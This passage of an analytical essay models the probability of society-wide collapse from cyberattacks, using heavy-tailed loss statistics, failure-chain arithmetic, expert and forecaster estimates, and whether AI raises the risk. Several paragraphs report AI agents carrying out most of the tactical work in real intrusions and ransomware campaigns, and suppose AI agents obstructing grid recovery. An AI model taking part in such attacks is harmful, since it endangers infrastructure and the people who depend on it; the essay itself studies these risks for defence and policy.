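If victims report nine-tenths of losses, the total is about $70 billion. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) sensibly treat the $500 billion figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate and warn against equating a yearly total with the damage from one incident.

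On the central estimate, one year of cybercrime costs more than all 24 major events did in 27 years. Yet this barely disrupts society, because the loss comes to about $60 a year for each person in the world. When one firm is robbed, its bank, suppliers and repair technicians keep working. Much of the loss is also money that thieves take and then spend, so the economy produces nearly as much as before.

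A $500 billion loss of output in one week would be most of what the United States produces in that time. Everyone would need the same technicians, spare parts and emergency loans at once. Withstanding a steady yearly loss, however large, is poor evidence that a country could cope with this.

### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

Most cyber incidents are cheap and a few are extremely expensive. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a study of more than 12,000 incidents by Romanosky, in which the average cost was $6 million but the median was only $170,000. The standard formula for such a heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto formula,

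P(X > x) = (x / m)^(−a)

where X is the loss from an event, *m* is the smallest loss the formula covers, and *a* sets how quickly larger losses become rare. Events above $100 billion are then 10^a times as rare as events above $10 billion.

The exponent *a* also determines whether the average loss is finite. If losses are sorted into bands of $1 billion to $10 billion, $10 billion to $100 billion, and so on, losses in each band are ten times as large as in the band below but 10^a times as rare. If *a* is 1.5, each band adds about a third as much to the average as the band below it, so the average is finite. If *a* is 1, every band adds the same amount, and if *a* is 0.7, each adds twice as much as the one below. When *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless something limits the size of losses.

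Losses must have an upper limit, since nobody can lose more than the world owns. But the average loss then depends on where we set that limit. The table assumes a minimum loss of $1 billion.

| *a* | How much rarer $100 billion is than $10 billion | Average with a limit of $100 billion | Limit of $1 trillion | Limit of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | $7 billion | $16 billion | $35 billion |
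| 1 | 10 times | $5 billion | $7 billion | $9 billion |
| 1.5 | 32 times | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion | $3.0 billion |

With an exponent of 0.7, events that nobody has ever seen can make up most of the average.

The estimate of *a* from *n* recorded losses is *n* divided by the sum of ln(x/m) over those losses. Estimates from Johansmeyer's figures vary widely depending on which events are included.

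| Events used | *a* | Implied rate of events above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.5 | 8% a year |
| The ten costliest | 1.3 | 3% a year |
| The seven since 2009 | 1.0 | 0.3% a year |

The highest rate is nearly 30 times the lowest, although all three come from the same list. The fit to all 24 events implies that about two of them should have passed $100 billion, but none did. Missing data may partly explain this, because less costly events get less publicity, and leaving them out makes large ones look more common than they are.

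### Stolen records have a heavier tail than costs

Researchers have better data on stolen records than on dollar losses. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, studied American breaches of more than 10,000 records. For hacks, the exponent fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015, so huge breaches became relatively more common. They note that Edwards and colleagues found no such worsening in breaches generally.

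A curve with an upper limit fitted the sizes of the hacks better than a pure Pareto curve, which makes sense because a thief cannot steal more records than the largest database holds. Wheatley and colleagues put the limit at tens of billions of records and expected it to rise.

Costs grow more slowly than the number of records. If cost is proportional to records raised to the power *b*, the exponent for cost is a/b. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of *b*. With *a* at 0.35, they give

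0.35 / 0.76 ≈ 0.5 and 0.35 / 0.3 ≈ 1.2

One estimate implies an infinite average cost, and the other a finite one. The value of 0.76 comes from breaches of up to 100,000 records, while the value of 0.3 comes from data that include much larger breaches, so 1.2 is probably the better guide to the extremes. Neither estimate covers attacks that stop machinery.

### An attack the size of 11 September

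Research on terrorism provides a good model for estimating the probability of extreme events. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how likely an attack as deadly as the 2001 attack on New York had been, given the record of other attacks. The New York attack killed 2,749 people by their count, and the next deadliest killed about 500.

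They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the one on New York, so that it could not influence the answer. They then drew thousands of random samples from the rest, fitted a curve to the tail of each, and calculated the chance of at least one attack that large. With a Pareto curve, the chance per attack was 0.000027, which gives

1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 30 per cent

over the 40 years. Other curves fitted the data about equally well, so Clauset and Woodard reported them all.

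| Curve | Chance, 1968 to 2007 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, attacks with at least 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Pareto, starting point re-estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

They concluded that the attack was not an outlier. Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended even more on assumptions. They put the chance of another such attack at 4 to 12 per cent if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and at 64 to 94 per cent if there were 10,000.

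Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned how to model such extremes and whether attacks are independent. One attack can affect the next, because terrorists copy one another and governments tighten security after a disaster. The same problems apply to cyberattacks. Clauset and Woodard had data on thousands of attacks, and deaths are easier to count than costs. An estimate of cyber losses based on 24 doubtful figures should therefore have a much wider range than theirs.

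### Has the worst already happened?

Johansmeyer thinks the "big one" has probably already happened. Victims can often restore software from copies, whereas a bombed bridge has to be rebuilt. The political scientist Max Smeets has argued that cyber weapons also lose their value quickly once defenders know about them. On this view, forecasts such as Lloyd's $3.5 trillion scenario extrapolate much too far from limited data, since that figure is about ten times the total for all 24 events.

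Halstead and Righetti reply that luck and the attackers' choices helped limit the damage in 2017. An accidental off switch in WannaCry halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions, with modest changes to the code, could plausibly have cost around $100 billion.

Lists of losses leave out such near misses. Wheatley and colleagues give the example of the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant, which kept one outside power line during the 2011 Japanese tsunami and escaped the complete blackout that struck its neighbour, Fukushima Daiichi. A list of accidents would omit Daini, and PHP2Shell would not appear on Johansmeyer's list for the same reason.

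A short record also tends to understate the worst case, because a smaller sample of events is less likely to include a very large one. Under the Pareto formula, doubling the number of events typically multiplies the largest loss by 2^(1/a), which is 1.6 if *a* is 1.5 and 2.7 if *a* is 0.7.

Johansmeyer is more convincing about ordinary cyber catastrophes, which rich economies have absorbed easily. But the record is so short that a few lucky escapes can hide a serious danger, which makes Halstead and Righetti more convincing about extreme losses. Even their worst case is a loss of around $100 billion, which is far short of collapse.

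### Why no sum of money marks the point of collapse

A loss curve records only the dollar size of a loss, so events with very different effects can sit at the same point on it. Stealing $300 from every American would cause a loss of about $100 billion, and GovAI estimates that a blackout that left 100 million people without power for a week would cost about the same. Only the blackout would stop water pumps and hospital equipment.

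Prices are also a poor guide to what people cannot live without. Farming makes up less than 1 per cent of US output, but a country that lost all its food would lose far more than 1 per cent of its wellbeing. Food is cheap because it is plentiful, and its price would soar if it ran out. In a collapse, people might even stop accepting money.

Larger incidents can also cause different kinds of damage. A hospital with three days of diesel loses some money on each of the first three days of a blackout, but on the fourth day its patients may die. A curve fitted to losses from shorter outages can't predict the harm after the fuel runs out.

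The size and wealth of the country also matter. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami cost Japan more than $200 billion, but its government and most of its economy kept working. The 2010 earthquake cost Haiti about $8 billion, more than the country produced in a year. It killed well over 100,000 people and wrecked much of the government.

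## How far AI should move the historical estimate

Accidents and human attackers caused almost all of the blackouts and losses in the historical record. If AI attackers behave very differently, that record may be a poor guide. Steinhardt argued that newness alone should not raise an estimate much, so anyone who wants to raise it has to explain which of the five links AI changes and how.

### What AI might change

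Human hackers can manage only a few difficult targets at a time. The group that cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 attacked three companies. AI raises this limit, because an attacker with enough computing power can run more copies of the same agent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to attack 17 organisations in a month in early 2025 and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the Chinese campaign later that year.

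Striking many targets at once affects several links in the failure chain. It makes a wide intrusion more likely and can stop several services even if failures don't spread from one to another. It also slows recovery, because neighbouring regions need their own repair crews and generators. CSIS imagines such an attack in 2030, with Americans losing power, telephones, flights and access to their money at once. It calls the scenario "unnervingly plausible" and points to Mythos, which completed 73 per cent of expert hacking tasks in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. But that score measures skill at breaking in, which is only the start of the scenario.

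NotPetya was a fixed program, but AI agents could watch which systems engineers restore and attack those during the repairs. But a blackout would also hamper the attacker. Agents usually run in distant data centres and reach their targets over the internet, and many of those connections fail within hours of losing power. Engineers can also cut a control room off from outside networks before restarting it. The attacker would then have to rely on programs already hidden in the equipment, which could adapt much less than a live agent.

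Skilled labour may also stop being scarce. GovAI found that operational capacity was the main constraint on a $100 billion grid attack, and AI agents might supply it. CSIS expects terrorist groups and even individuals to become capable of large attacks. Some of them would not fear retaliation, and neither would an AI system acting on its own. But such a system would need electricity and working data centres to pursue almost any goal, which makes it less likely to cause a lasting blackout deliberately. It could still cause one by misjudging the effects of its actions.

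### What AI leaves alone

Defenders can use the same models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the US government and more than 150 companies $100 million in credits to look for flaws using Mythos. If AI helps both sides equally, the attacker's share of machines stays the same. But a browser maker can send out a fix overnight, while a water company may have to wait months to update its pump controllers. AI may therefore help defenders of ordinary software more than defenders of operational technology.

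Much of the repair work is physical. AI cannot stop a crew from driving to a substation and switching the power back on by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015. This protection lasts only as long as utilities employ people who know how to do it.

The states best able to attack already hold back, so making them more capable may not change their behaviour much. In late 2025, forecasters gave a 6 per cent chance that a Russian government cyberattack would cause physical damage or casualties in a NATO country's energy or transport systems within 18 months, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. Russia has cut off power in Ukraine by hacking, so this low figure probably reflects its reluctance to attack NATO more than a lack of skill.

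AI therefore seems to affect the first link most and the last link least. Its effect on the fourth link, whether an outage outlasts reserves and repair, is the hardest to judge, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

### A chain with invented numbers

Suppose that, before AI, one attacker a year seriously tries to bring down a country through its infrastructure. With AI, ten attackers try each year, and each is ten times as likely to achieve a wide intrusion. In the last column, AI also helps attackers obstruct the recovery. All the inputs are invented.

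| | Before AI | AI helps attackers break in | AI also obstructs recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Intrusion succeeds widely | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Essential services stop | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Failure spreads between sectors | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Outage outlasts reserves and repair | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| Order fails and does not return | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of collapse in a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |

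Each percentage assumes that the earlier links have already happened. Ten times as many attempts and ten times the success rate raise the result at most a hundredfold. The increase can be smaller because no probability can exceed one. If a wide intrusion had started at 20 per cent, it could have become only five times as likely, and the total would have risen only fiftyfold. Defenders also learn from each attempt, so the tenth attacker would probably do worse than the first.

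Obstructing recovery multiplies the result by another 20. The effect might be larger, because a longer outage also puts more strain on social order. If that strain raised the probability of the last link from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance of collapse would be 1 in 125 a year.

A link with probability *p* can raise the total by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If a wide intrusion already has a 50 per cent chance, perfect hacking could only double the total. The fourth link, at 2 per cent, could raise it fiftyfold, so evidence about recovery is much more useful than another test of how well AI can break in. The last link's probability could also rise, but nobody can run an experiment on social collapse. Utilities can test recovery, for example by restarting an isolated part of a grid while testers with AI agents try to stop them.

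### Models of AI-assisted attack

A team led by the research group SaferAI has replaced invented numbers with expert estimates for some of these quantities. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, it modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing emails to the sabotage of large infrastructure. Each model calculates

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

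The team estimates an attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps, such as getting in and moving through the network, and assumes that every step must succeed. Small improvements at each step can therefore raise the overall chance a lot. In a ten-step attack, raising each step's chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent raises the overall chance from 11 to 35 per cent.

The team asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve hacking problems of a given difficulty, using problems from two sets, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms, through a Delphi study, in which experts give separate estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. This took so much work that for the other eight scenarios the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts.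 A computer then drew random values from the experts' ranges to estimate the spread of possible damage.

Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025. It rose further when the team assumed AI that could solve every problem in both sets. AI has improved so much since October 2025 that the second case is probably closer to current AI.

For infrastructure, the more capable AI increased the number of attackers targeting large facilities more than the number targeting small ones, but it increased successful attacks more at small facilities. If this is right, AI will lead attackers to try bigger targets before it helps them succeed there.

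The infrastructure figures came from imaginary experts rather than a human panel, though one specialist checked them for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where both kinds of estimate exist, the imaginary experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human panel's on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in damage was far higher, in places more than ten times as high. The infrastructure results may therefore be much too low.

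The models also leave out defenders' use of AI, which makes the danger look larger, and they do not treat rare, extreme losses separately, which may make it look smaller. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. The calculation ends with the money lost in each attack, so we can learn about the first two links in the chain from it, but very little about whether a society would recover.

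### Updating the estimate as evidence arrives

Many AI companies have promised extra safeguards once their models give attackers "meaningful" or "significant" help. Jackson and colleagues complain that the companies rarely define these words and treat danger as yes-or-no. They propose using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities, given the values of the quantities that directly affect it. When new evidence changes the estimate for one quantity, analysts can use the rules of probability to update the others. The SaferAI models are simple networks of this kind.

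The invented chain can show how an update works. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI can seriously obstruct recovery. If it can, the fourth link has a probability of 40 per cent, and if it cannot, 2 per cent. Now a utility holds the restart drill described above. Suppose the testers would stop the restart 80 per cent of the time if AI can obstruct real recoveries, and 20 per cent of the time if it cannot. If they do stop it, the chance that AI can obstruct recovery rises to

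(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63 per cent

| Result of the drill | Chance that AI can obstruct recovery | Fourth link | Chance of collapse in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drill yet | 30% | 13% | 1 in 1,500 |
| Testers stop the restart | 63% | 26% | 1 in 770 |
| Engineers restart the grid | 10% | 6% | 1 in 3,500 |

The final estimate is more than four times as high after one result as after the other. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, called sensitivity analysis, to find which developments would matter most.

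A network cannot supply its own inputs, so somebody still has to justify the 80 and 20 per cent. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI attacks are scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Engineers have used such networks to study ship collisions and chain reactions in chemical plants, where serious accidents are also rare. But attackers change their methods when defences improve, so a network for cyberattacks needs more frequent revision. For their own example, Jackson and colleagues chose phishing, which is far better documented than attacks on power grids.

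### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how likely it is that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will do at least $100 billion in damage or pass a threshold for harm to people. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) and 35 per cent among the general public. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031 at one in four. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

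Spread evenly over 25 years, these two forecasts amount to about 4 or 5 per cent a year. Fits to Johansmeyer's list of past cyber events gave between 0.3 and 8 per cent a year for losses above $100 billion. The forecasts are within that range but far above the lowest estimate, which uses only events since 2009. The comparison is rough because the forecasts cover every kind of AI disaster.

The word "catastrophic" can also mislead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, one expert points out that cyberattacks already cost more than $20 billion a year, which counts as catastrophic on the study's scale. The expert expects huge attacks to keep succeeding, but thinks defenders will more often detect them and rebuild.

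### Does any reference class fit AI?

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for reference classes for a more extreme event, human extinction caused by superhuman AI. The results for a 50-year period varied enormously.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |
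| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |

Estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how we combine the classes. They vary partly because we can count cases differently. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule that gives a probability of 0.5 / (*n* + 1) after *n* cases without extinction. That is about 0.6 per cent if we count 80 separate inventions, but about 6 per cent if we group them into seven categories.

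Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with another comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. In the case of a breach, anyone who thinks that one could easily end a society has to give great weight to cases like the capture of Atahualpa, while someone who thinks it practically impossible has to assume that thousands of accidental failures are a good guide to deliberate attacks.

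In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any use of such figures in government policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only with similar past cases, a reliable theory or good judgement. Asteroid forecasts have the first two, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasts of extinction by AI have neither, so they are guesses. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

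A forecaster's good track record is only weak evidence that their forecasts of rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to expose this flaw. On the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster in any major economy by the end of 2024. The 84 forecasters settled on about 1 per cent, and it did not happen. That result barely favours their forecast over one of 10 per cent, because the outcome was only 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 times as likely under the lower forecast.

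The objection applies less to the early links in a breach's failure chain, because engineers have both past cases and good theory for them. They have much less of either for the later links, or for estimating how far AI changes those links. An estimate for the whole chain is therefore partly well founded and partly a guess, and whoever gives it should say which part is which.

### Deciding without a reliable number

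Governments still have to decide how much to spend on protection, whether or not they publish a probability. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at Narayanan and Kapoor's blog AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology), wrote that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make matters worse. Another reader of the blog argued that any choice of priorities reflects a judgement about likelihood, even if the person choosing insists they are uncertain.

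A simple calculation supports this reply. Suppose a country could halve the risk of a $1 trillion blackout by spending $1 billion a year on spare transformers and restart drills. The spending pays for itself, on average, if the yearly chance of such a blackout is above

$1 billion / (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 0.2 per cent

A government that refuses because of the cost is acting as if the chance were below 0.2 per cent. To decide, it only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure.

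Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk from AI were negligible. Spare transformers come close to meeting that standard because they also help after storms. If they saved $600 million a year in ordinary emergencies, the net cost of protecting against the great blackout would be $400 million a year, and the break-even chance would fall to 0.08 per cent.

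Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is less helpful for measures without side benefits, such as a ban on releasing certain models. They argue that a government should not limit people's freedom based on a guess it cannot explain to them. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for bans than for spare parts. But the government still has to judge the risk, because allowing a release also exposes people to a danger they did not choose.

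### One decisive blow or accumulated damage

All these estimates are for a single breach that strikes a society in its normal condition. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. In the *decisive* kind, a superintelligent system causes the disaster abruptly. In the *accumulative* kind, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years until it collapses after an event it would once have withstood.

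Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have destroyed public trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and governments watch their citizens constantly. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots spread, people no longer believe official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

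The historical record fits the accumulative account better than the decisive one. Angkor's centre had been declining for decades before its canals failed, and civil war had split the Inca Empire before Pizarro arrived. In the study of 324 states, a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries. The clearest decisive case is the Tambora eruption, which physically destroyed two tiny kingdoms, something a breach could not do.

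But Kasirzadeh's story does not show that accumulated damage determines whether a shock causes collapse. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be worse than any power failure on record, and might be disastrous even for healthy societies. A better test would be whether a weakened society collapses after a blackout like the one in Spain.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity as a whole recovered when past civilisations collapsed, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption now spreads fast. It also counts against the conclusion, because it struck nearly every country at once and their governments and food supplies mostly held up.

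Damage accumulates only if it arrives faster than a society repairs it. Suppose each serious attack costs a country 10 points of some measure of resilience, and the country can regain up to 12 points a year. With one attack a year it recovers fully every time. With two attacks a year it loses

2 × 10 − 12 = 8 points a year

and a country that started at 100 would be below 50 within seven years. AI that merely made ordinary attacks more frequent could therefore push a country from full recovery into steady decline, without any single attack being worse than those of the past. A breach at the end of such a decline would be a trigger, which supports only the weak form of the claim.

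There is little sign so far that cyberattacks have put any country under more strain than it could withstand. Governments could check whether this is changing by recording how long hospitals, utilities and banks take to recover from attacks of similar size. If recovery times kept lengthening as AI attacks became more common, the past would be a less reliable guide to how much a society can withstand.
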